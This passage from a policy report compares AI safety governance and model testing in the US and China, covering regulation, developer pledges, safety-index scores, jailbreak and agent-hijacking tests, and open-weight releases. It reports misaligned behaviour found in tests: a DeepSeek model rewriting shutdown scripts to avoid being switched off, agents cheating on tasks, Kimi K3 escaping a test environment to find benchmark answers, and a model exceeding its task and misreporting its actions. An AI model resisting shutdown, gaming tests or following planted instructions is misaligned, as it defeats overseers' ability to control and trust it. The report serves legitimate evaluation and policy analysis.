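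Sceptics think the system's purpose is political control. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's goals constrain what Chinese companies and scientists can do, and that much of what the state means by AI safety is "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies. Sheehan and Singer, who take the new frameworks more seriously, agree that control over political content has driven the binding rules. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*).

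Expertise is the harder problem. To test whether a model would help someone make a virus more dangerous, the CAC would need biologists, secure facilities and engineers who can draw out a model's hidden abilities. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China's testing for frontier risks lagged behind that of the United States.

The sceptics describe the present system more accurately. It has no known test for catastrophic risk, and its officials have spent three years learning to check for other kinds of risk. But the sceptics' argument is weaker as a forecast, because Shanghai AI Lab and others in China already have the missing expertise. The CAC could probably draw on that expertise sooner than Congress could agree on a licensing law. The clearest sign that it intended to would be the addition of a biological or cyber test to the registration standard, with a pass mark much stricter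 than 95%.

### China on the eight criteria

| Criterion | Binding rules | Guidance and plans |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Mainly content, labelling, data and the protection of minors | CBRN misuse, cyberattack and loss of control |
| Legal force | Strong for public services | None yet |
| Sight before release | Public services only; ethics committees may see other projects | Standards for the development stage, announced in November 2026 |
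| Stopping power | Regulators can refuse or suspend a public service | "Circuit breakers" for extreme situations |
| Independent testers | State offices test services, mainly for content | Optional third-party safety assessments |
| Security of weights | General cybersecurity duties | Theft of weights named as a risk |
| Incident reporting | Required for serious cybersecurity incidents | Guidelines on responding to AI incidents |
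| Durability | The 2023 measures are still in force | TC260 revises its framework every year |

China does better than the United States on legal force, on the government's view of models before release, and on having a power to stop AI systems that was designed for AI. It does worse on the range of risks its binding rules cover, because California's law names CBRN weapons and loss of control and the Chinese registration standard does not. Chinese companies make some voluntary safety commitments, but these don't change what the state requires.

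The independence of the CAC's testers is hard to judge. They answer to the state rather than to the developer, which cannot be said of the auditors in the White House Accord, but the state also wants Chinese AI to succeed. If the CAC approved a dangerous model for that reason, no Chinese newspaper or opposition politician would be likely to expose it.

Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or within one hour if critical infrastructure is involved. The rule may leave out near misses, as California's does, because an incident's severity depends largely on the damage done. An AI agent that escaped from a test and did little harm might not count.

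China's Interim Measures have been in force for more than three years, while their American counterpart, Biden's executive order, lasted less than 15 months. The Measures stayed in force even while Beijing wanted its AI companies to grow as fast as possible. But they are agency rules, and the leadership could relax them without a vote or a public explanation if it decided that registration was causing China to lose the AI race.

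## Developers' commitments and safety ratings across countries

Chinese developers could still voluntarily do what China's binding rules leave out. American developers were in much the same position until California's law took effect in January 2026. In two sets of promises from 2024, developers in both countries said what they would do about severe risks. Those promises can be compared with what the developers have published since.

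### Seoul and the Chinese pledges

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in it the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards couldn't keep the risk below that point.

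The signatories included most of the leading American developers, France's Mistral and one Chinese company, Zhipu, now known as Z.ai. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. Four more companies joined later, two of them Chinese (01.AI and MiniMax).

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic version, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, but not Moonshot. All 17 promised to set up safety teams, have experts attack their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, tell the public about their models' limits, and research frontier risks.

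Singer finds that the two texts are similar and sometimes identical, but they differ on the point that matters most for catastrophic risk. The Seoul signatories promised to set red lines and to stop if they couldn't avoid crossing them, while the Chinese signatories promised "realistic safety risk baselines" without saying what they would do if a model exceeded one. The Chinese signatories also promised to prioritize testing in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, but testing in those fields is unlikely to reveal whether a model can help make a weapon. They did promise safety measures for open-source releases, which Singer counts as a strength of the Chinese text.

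The Chinese pledges also have more state backing. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides the alliance that organised them, and Singer notes that the alliance's work in 2019 and 2020 laid the groundwork for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company might therefore treat a voluntary pledge as advance notice of a law, although no such law on catastrophic risk has followed yet.

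A revised version came out in July 2025 as CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It adds promises to cooperate internationally and to prevent the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios". It omits the phrase "uncontrollable elements", which the 2024 text had asked companies to study in AI agents. The revision is therefore stronger on misuse but weaker on loss of control.

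### Who has published a safety framework

METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies that had published frameworks by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). All 12 had signed the Seoul commitments. The table sorts the 20 Seoul signatories by home country, using that count and the list of missing frameworks in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

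| Home country | Signatories | With a framework | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | 3 | 0 | Zhipu, 01.AI, MiniMax |
| France | 1 | 0 | Mistral |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada and South Korea | 3 | 2 | Samsung |

IBM and Samsung have published related documents that don't fulfill the Seoul promise. Z.ai and Mistral still had no framework in June 2026. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had signed only the Chinese pledges, had none either.

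This is one of the clearest differences between American and Chinese developers, and it favours the American ones. It doesn't extend to allied and excluded states as groups, because the EU's leading developer broke the same promise as Zhipu. A lack of know-how in China doesn't explain it either, since Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework in the summer of 2025, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models based on it, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

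A published framework can also commit a developer to very little. In a survey reported by the Future of Life Institute (2025), xAI said that it had substantially implemented its framework. In 2026, expert reviewers called the same framework's risk thresholds "effectively non-binding" because it has no rule for what happens to a release when a model crosses one.

### The AI Safety Index

Those reviewers were grading companies for the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. An F counts as 0, a D as 1, a C as 2, a B as 3 and an A as 4, and a company's overall score is the average of its domain scores.

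| Developer | Country of owner | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | China | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 |

The five American-owned developers average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of about one letter grade. On this measure, American developers are more careful on average.

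American companies' scores vary widely, however. The best and worst are 2.01 apart, almost twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages. Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the American average falls to 0.99, only a quarter of a point above the Chinese one. xAI ranks below the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba, even though it can buy as many advanced chips as it can afford. Adding Mistral to the American companies gives an allied average of 1.54.

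A simple average gives Mistral as much weight as OpenAI. The three highest-scoring companies average 2.32 and also build many of the most capable models, so a defender of the chip controls could reasonably cite their average as a measure of how carefully developers handle the most dangerous models today. But the safety case would then depend on three companies, and chip controls don't ensure that those three stay ahead of xAI or Meta.

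The gap also varies greatly by domain. The averages below convert the published letter grades into numbers, so they are approximate.

| Domain | American average | Chinese average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.78 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 1.47 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 | 1.37 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
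| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0.11 |

"Current harms" is the category that depends most on how models and companies behave. It covers results on public safety benchmarks, privacy and real incidents, such as xAI's chatbot producing sexual images of minors. The two countries score almost the same in it, but much of it has little to do with catastrophic risk. Risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, is far more relevant to that risk. All three Chinese companies got an F in risk assessment, though they may have run tests without publishing them.

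Even the leading companies did badly on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers found no company with a credible plan.

### How far to trust the scores

The index partly measures how much companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice and can't verify what companies report. It can't grade the protection of model weights because companies disclose too little.

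The institute also sent each company a survey, which Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral didn't answer. These four average 0.58, and the five that answered average 1.83. That gap of 1.25 is larger than the one between the United States and China. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, but careful companies may also be more willing to answer. Z.ai answered and scored only 0.01 more than Alibaba, which suggests that answering alone doesn't raise a score much.

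Chinese industry insiders object to being judged "through a Western lens", according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* (2026). Several indicators do favour companies that take part in international schemes such as the Seoul commitments or the EU's code of practice. To reduce this bias, the institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation, and one of the seven reviewers heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

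The guide may have helped the Chinese companies. The index attributes the ratings of all three largely to "the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". Their ratings therefore reflect both what the state requires and what the companies choose to do, and they might have scored below 0.74 on voluntary measures alone. American scores increasingly reflect legal requirements too. In March 2026 Anthropic updated a separate compliance framework whose threshold for large-scale harm is much like the one in California's law.

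Small differences in the scores mean little, because not every reviewer graded every domain and each could weigh the indicators differently. The index's text and table are also inconsistent. The best grade for existential safety is C- in the text, but the table has no grade above D+, and OpenAI's overall grade is C+ in the text but C in the table. Changing a D+ to a C- in one domain would change an overall score by only about 0.07, so these errors are too small to erase the gap between the countries, but they could easily reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba.

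Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. That could explain why all the grades are low, but not why the Chinese ones are lower. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers add their own safeguards. The three Chinese companies also release open-weight models, so this might account for part of the gap. It can't account for the missing frameworks, because a company can release a model's weights and still explain how it decided that doing so was safe.

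The choice of companies also matters. The index covers only three Chinese companies, a small sample of Chinese AI. It left out Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent, and kept DeepSeek even though the company had no top-ten model when the institute made its selection in April.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, updated its ratings of companies' safety frameworks in July 2026. These are the nearest available check on the Future of Life Institute's grades for safety frameworks, but the two are not fully independent. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for those grades, so both sets of ratings could contain the same mistakes.

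### American developers weaken their promises to pause

The Seoul promise to stop if a model became too dangerous was the strongest part of the voluntary system. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped their versions.

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. Under its current policy, it would consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors are doing. When deciding whether to go ahead with a model, it may treat the fact that rivals' models are about as dangerous as a reason to proceed. If that comparison plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision.

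OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer's model has already raised the general level of risk. OpenAI must announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than that developer's, and show that the change doesn't increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind has in effect removed the pause commitments that earlier versions of its framework contained, and the reviewers found that Meta had backed away from its own.

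Companies that explain these changes cite competition. They argue that if a careful developer stops and the others don't, it loses its influence over the technology, and a less careful company may build the dangerous model anyway. This worry is reasonable, and a promise that nobody would keep isn't worth much. But if every company makes its caution depend on the others, the least careful one sets the standard for all. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

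The new conditions refer to competitors in general, so an American developer could cite an American rival as a reason not to wait even if China fell two years behind.

Around June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. All three would want companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms that others could verify. In September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A joint pause would answer the objection that developers who pause would fall behind their competitors, but it would need Beijing's agreement, and nobody has settled what would start or end it.

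### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI soon held back a model unilaterally. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, writes that they test whether the model stays within its task and accurately reports what it has done. A model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its actions is harder to supervise, so these results bear directly on the risk of losing control of it.

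OpenAI scrapped Astra 6.1 just before its annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the decision followed other recent pauses in development over similar concerns. The decision is better evidence of caution than a published framework, because the company gave something up. OpenAI may also have been thinking of the authorities, since it signed the White House Accord the next day and California's attorney general was investigating its earlier incidents.

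OpenAI withheld the product but said it would keep developing the same base model, so any danger from using it inside the company remained. It released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A Chinese developer that quietly dropped a model for the same reasons would get no credit for it abroad, so we can't conclude from this case that American companies withhold models more often.

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right choice but calls it "incredibly worrying" that the choice was OpenAI's to make. No American law required the company to test for these behaviours or to act on the results, and its competitors could legally release a model that had failed the same tests.

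## Tests of American and Chinese models' safeguards

Ratings of developers depend heavily on what the companies publish. Testers can avoid relying on this by giving models from both countries the same dangerous requests and comparing the answers. Most such tests measure safeguards against misuse, meaning whether a model refuses to help someone who wants to do harm. Fewer look for misalignment, where the model does something its developer didn't want, such as cheating on a task or resisting being switched off. The best American models have clearly done better on misuse, but neither country has a clear lead on misalignment.

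### DeepSeek in 2025

CAISI published the best-known comparison in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

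Many of these requests seem to have concerned ordinary crime. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* mentions phishing and malware, and Just Security reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. A developer that lets its model write malware for anyone may not have much stronger safeguards against biological misuse, but the 94% figure is only indirect evidence of that.

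CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on leading American models. In these simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

In a statement released with the results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". Trump had directed CAISI in his AI Action Plan to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and CAISI's public comparisons use American models as the baseline. This affects which weaknesses the public hears about, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

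### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in 2026

Ten months later, the results for a newer Chinese model were mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examines what was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. The testers gave it 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, first directly and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded. GLM-5.2 also resisted attacks tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the closed American models. The 94% figure is therefore out of date as a typical result for Chinese models.

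GLM-5.2 did worse on the tests closest to catastrophic risk. It answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, and in more detail. It also never refused in ten tasks that required it to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). Unlike the 30 cyber requests, these tasks did not state a malicious purpose, so an attacker could get help by leaving the purpose out. This is hard to prevent because security researchers give models the same tasks for legitimate reasons.

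Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, had the same weakness. In a joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that its safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits or attacking a simulated company network. It usually failed to complete the attack because it lacked the ability. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most successful closed models did so six and seven times. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

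The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the step counts compare how well the models can attack, not how readily they would help a criminal. Moonshot has since curbed Kimi's offensive cyber abilities, according to an October newsletter headline from Concordia AI.

### Hosted services and downloaded weights

In its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used the American models through cloud services, with the same filters that ordinary customers face, but downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers with no filters added. CAISI acknowledges that the Chinese developers' own services might have given different results, especially on safeguards.

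This comparison is reasonable for assessing catastrophic risk, because a criminal would choose the version without filters and could also remove the refusals trained into the weights. The comparison is less fair as a measure of how careful the developers are, because it sets a complete American product against one part of a Chinese product.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tested the model with and without guardrails, and found that the guardrails raised its resistance to jailbreaks by 18 to 47 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. A difference that large could explain much of a moderate gap between two models. It probably couldn't explain the 86-point gap between 94% and 8%, although the two organisations used different tests.

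OpenAI's gpt-oss also helps separate the effect of nationality from that of open weights, because it is an American model that anyone can download. TechRepublic gives a range of 5% to 12% for the American models in the 2025 test. If that range includes gpt-oss, an open-weight model can resist public jailbreaks well without a hosted service around it. TechRepublic also writes that CAISI ran the models from local weights, but this can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights outsiders can't download.

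### What Chinese testers found

Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, tested 18 Chinese and foreign models in July 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven areas of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. The lab sorted the models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can release a green model routinely. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and development or deployment of a red model should stop.

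No model from either country was in the red zone. On deception and self-replication, most were in the green zone, and the exceptions were some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These results don't suggest a large difference between the countries. But the zones are broad, so two models in the same zone could differ a good deal, and the lab set the red lines itself. The models are also more than a year old.

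Concordia AI compares models more regularly through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which gives each model a risk index based on its dangerous abilities and its safety. The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families had consistently low risk in all four areas, and only those two families consistently resisted jailbreaks. The cyber, biological and chemical risk indices for DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen rose early and then fell. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok.

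This is better evidence of an American lead than CAISI's results, because a Beijing organisation has no obvious reason to favour American companies. But the lead was for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, not Grok.

In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stopped improving. In August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These findings are compatible, because a model's risk index can rise if its dangerous abilities grow faster than its safeguards improve. Concordia had launched a second version of the platform in July, so a change in method may explain part of the rise.

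The November assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro is also a sign that DeepSeek is changing its approach to risk assessment. In June the company received an F for risk assessment in the AI Safety Index. It then commissioned Concordia AI to test V4 Pro for cyber, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia says that it agreed on its fee in advance and that DeepSeek couldn't revise or veto the findings.

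According to those findings, the model is much safer than its predecessor and has weaker dangerous abilities than the best open and closed models, but jailbreaks tailored to it lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points. It also beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might help someone solve problems in laboratory work. If "0813" refers to 13 August, the public got these results more than three months after that version was ready.

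### The American yardstick

The American models that CAISI used for comparison in these safeguard tests all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that did best in Concordia's monitoring. Comparing against other American developers' models might have produced quite different results.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of dangerous request, for four leading American models tested under identical conditions. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300, and jailbreaking Grok in its weakest area cost $24. Other developers already used defences against every type of attack that worked, so the companies with weaker safeguards could have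 adopted them.

Newer models differ in a similar way, but by less. The security company Gray Swan tests safeguards against requests for help with biological weapons. In November 2026, an attack had a 2.9% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in one attempt and a 6.2% chance of getting past those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon (Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*).

The strongest safeguards have improved quickly. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. Experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer one. A developer's effort and the age of its model can therefore matter at least as much as the country where the developer is based.

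### Signs of misalignment

A model with good safeguards against misuse may still behave badly when nobody is trying to misuse it. For example, a filter that blocks questions about viruses may do nothing to stop an agent from cheating or exceeding its instructions.

In Concordia's tests without guardrails, DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases to avoid being switched off. Guardrails reduced this to 12%. The model had only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods, so for now the results are more a warning about future models than evidence that this one could escape control.

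American models also misbehave, some much more often than others. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Neon and Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. These figures can't be compared with Concordia's, which measure resistance to shutdown rather than cheating.

Shanghai AI Lab's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, extended the lab's tests to how agents change as they add to their own memory and tools, and whether models would copy themselves when computing resources were limited.

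### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Neo Research found in June 2026 that Chinese models, like American ones, often recognise tests. Concordia often saw this in DeepSeek V4 Pro, including in the shutdown test, and advises caution about the results. The true figure could be higher than 40% if the model behaved better than usual, or lower if it treated the test as a game. The model also tended to search for answers directly or exploit flaws in the test environment.

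Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which weakens every comparison between American and Chinese models. If one country's models recognise tests more often, two models that behave identically in real use could get different scores.

The problem makes refusals harder to interpret than compliance, because a model that refuses a tester might still have answered a real criminal. If the model provides dangerous instructions, the tester has received them whatever the model guessed about the situation. DeepSeek's 94% compliance rate is therefore firmer evidence of weak safeguards than the American models' 8% is of strong ones.

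### Refusals and abilities

A refusal rate also doesn't measure how useful the answers are. CAISI's biology test measures whether a model complies and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answer is correct. A weak model that confidently gives wrong instructions would do badly on this test without helping anyone make a weapon.

The difference in ability matters because Chinese models are usually some months behind. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. The following example uses the compliance rates from the 2025 test and invented probabilities that a model's help makes an attack succeed.

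| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of complying with each request | 8% | 94% |
| Chance that the help makes an attack succeed | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of a successful attack after one request | 0.8% | 0.94% |
| Chance of a successful attack after up to 20 requests | 8.1% | 1% |

After one request, the two models are about equally dangerous. If an attacker can try up to 20 times until the model complies, and each attempt is independent, the better-protected model becomes eight times as dangerous as the other (1 − 0.92²⁰ is about 81%, and 10% of that is 8.1%). In practice, a company that hosts its model can notice repeated attempts and ban the user, but nobody can do that to a person running a downloaded model at home.

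A lack of ability is also a poor substitute for safeguards, because it doesn't last. CAISI and Britain's AISI both found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind closed models at hacking.

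## Open-weight releases by Chinese, American and European developers

Anyone who has downloaded GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 can keep it permanently, so neither its developer nor any government could recall it if testers later found that it helps people cause serious harm. Tech Policy Press observes that China seems to share its best models with everyone, while American companies keep even their older ones closed. This contrast is fading because some Chinese companies now withhold models and some American and European companies publish theirs.

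### What a developer gives up

A company that hosts its own model can filter requests, ban users, fix a weakness quickly and switch the model off. The June order against Anthropic worked because the Commerce Department only had to write to one company. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, no such order could have stopped people from running it. A government could still tell download sites to delete the files and cloud companies to stop running the model. That would deter casual users but leave the copies on private servers and abroad.

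Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that in August Kimi K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot can train its next model differently, but it can't change the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

The refusals trained into a model are also fairly easy to remove. A user can train the model a little further on examples of compliance, at a tiny fraction of the original training cost, until it stops refusing. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* discusses two possible remedies: building models that resist such tampering, and "machine unlearning", which tries to erase selected dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Critics say these methods damage useful abilities or fail against a determined attacker, but it is too early to dismiss them.

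A model's size gives some protection against misuse for now. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so the weights alone would fill the memory of about ten H200 chips. A criminal gang would probably have to rent that hardware, and the company renting it out might notice something suspicious, but a hostile state wouldn't have this difficulty.

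### What openness gives in return

Outsiders can examine an open model without permission. CAISI didn't need the Chinese developers' consent for its tests, whereas the White House could interrupt British testers' access to new American models in September. Researchers with the weights can also study how a model arrives at its answers, which they can't do through a chat window.

Open models help defenders too. Lawfare describes a company that used one to respond to a cyberattack, and did in hours what would usually take days. The company ran the model itself, so it didn't have to send sensitive data to anyone else. According to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, GLM-5.2 costs roughly a fifth as much as the American models it nearly matches. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that nobody else looks at (AsiaOne's *Moonshot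 curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026)).

On 12 June, a letter from one official cut off access to a leading model worldwide, which made the argument about power much stronger. Graylin and Rosenwasser recount that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day under a permissive licence and advertised it as borderless. A foreign hospital or ministry that downloads a model no longer depends on the goodwill of Washington or Beijing. By Graylin and Rosenwasser's figures, in late 2024 Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests to many models. In 2026 they accounted for about 61% of the use of its top models.

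Scientific American quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as warning that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI makes most of its money from closed models.

Whether these benefits outweigh the risks depends on what a model can do. Publishing a model that adds little to what attackers already have adds little risk. If a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, one malicious user among millions would be enough to cause serious harm, and outside scrutiny after the release would come too late. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes several levels of access, with full release only if credible evidence shows that the developer can keep the risks down. This seems right, but somebody other than the developer would have to judge the evidence.

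### Who published what

The gap between open and closed models depends on the task. Independent evaluators ranked Kimi K3 third among model families on several broad benchmarks, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (AKE, *China*, 2026), but it was much further behind in hacking and mathematics (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026). Lawfare puts the overall gap at about six months. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that Kimi K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one broad index in early December (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

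Three other launches in the autumn of 2026 make the pattern less clear. Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). In mid-November Alibaba, long one of the most generous publishers of weights, did not release those of its new flagship model (Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026). Amazon then released Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese open models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

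| Developer | Country | Model | Date | Distance from the frontier | Published tests for dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | United States | Llama 4 | April 2025 | Behind the leading closed models | Short summary by Meta |
| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss | August 2025 | Behind OpenAI's own o3 | Detailed tests by OpenAI before release |
| DeepSeek | China | V4 Pro | Spring 2026 | About 8 months | By Concordia AI, on a later version |
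| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months in hacking | By CAISI |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | About 6 months | By CAISI and UK AISI |
| Mistral | France | Large 4 | October 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | At least 3 months in hacking | Hacking test by Moonshot |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max (closed) | November 2026 | Level, according to Alibaba | Unclear |
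| Amazon | United States | Ergo | December 2026 | 65% on Amazon's coding test, against 85% for Claude Opus 5.5 | Unclear |

The most capable open models are Chinese, and outsiders have run most of the published tests on them. OpenAI set a better example with gpt-oss. Before the release, its researchers trained a copy to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as a criminal might. Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, found that even this copy did worse than o3, which was itself below the company's threshold for high risk. This is the right kind of test for an open release because it measures the model after someone has removed the safeguards. Publishing was also easier for OpenAI because gpt-oss was well behind its best model, whereas Moonshot and Z.ai have been publishing models close to the limit of what they can build.

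Six months may be a short head start in a field that moves this fast. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a test of long cyberattacks. Closed models were the first to score above zero. Irregular found that K3 was following the same path, and kept track of a long attack and recovered from failed attempts more reliably than GLM-5.2.

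### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its missing hacking lessons

Moonshot noticed during training that K3.1 Pro was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced this to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

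It then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task. To succeed, it had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing with the usual defences switched on.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security data | 90.5% |
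| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Further training would have raised the score 57 points above K3's, but the cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The model Moonshot published still solves well over twice as many of these tasks as the one it replaced.

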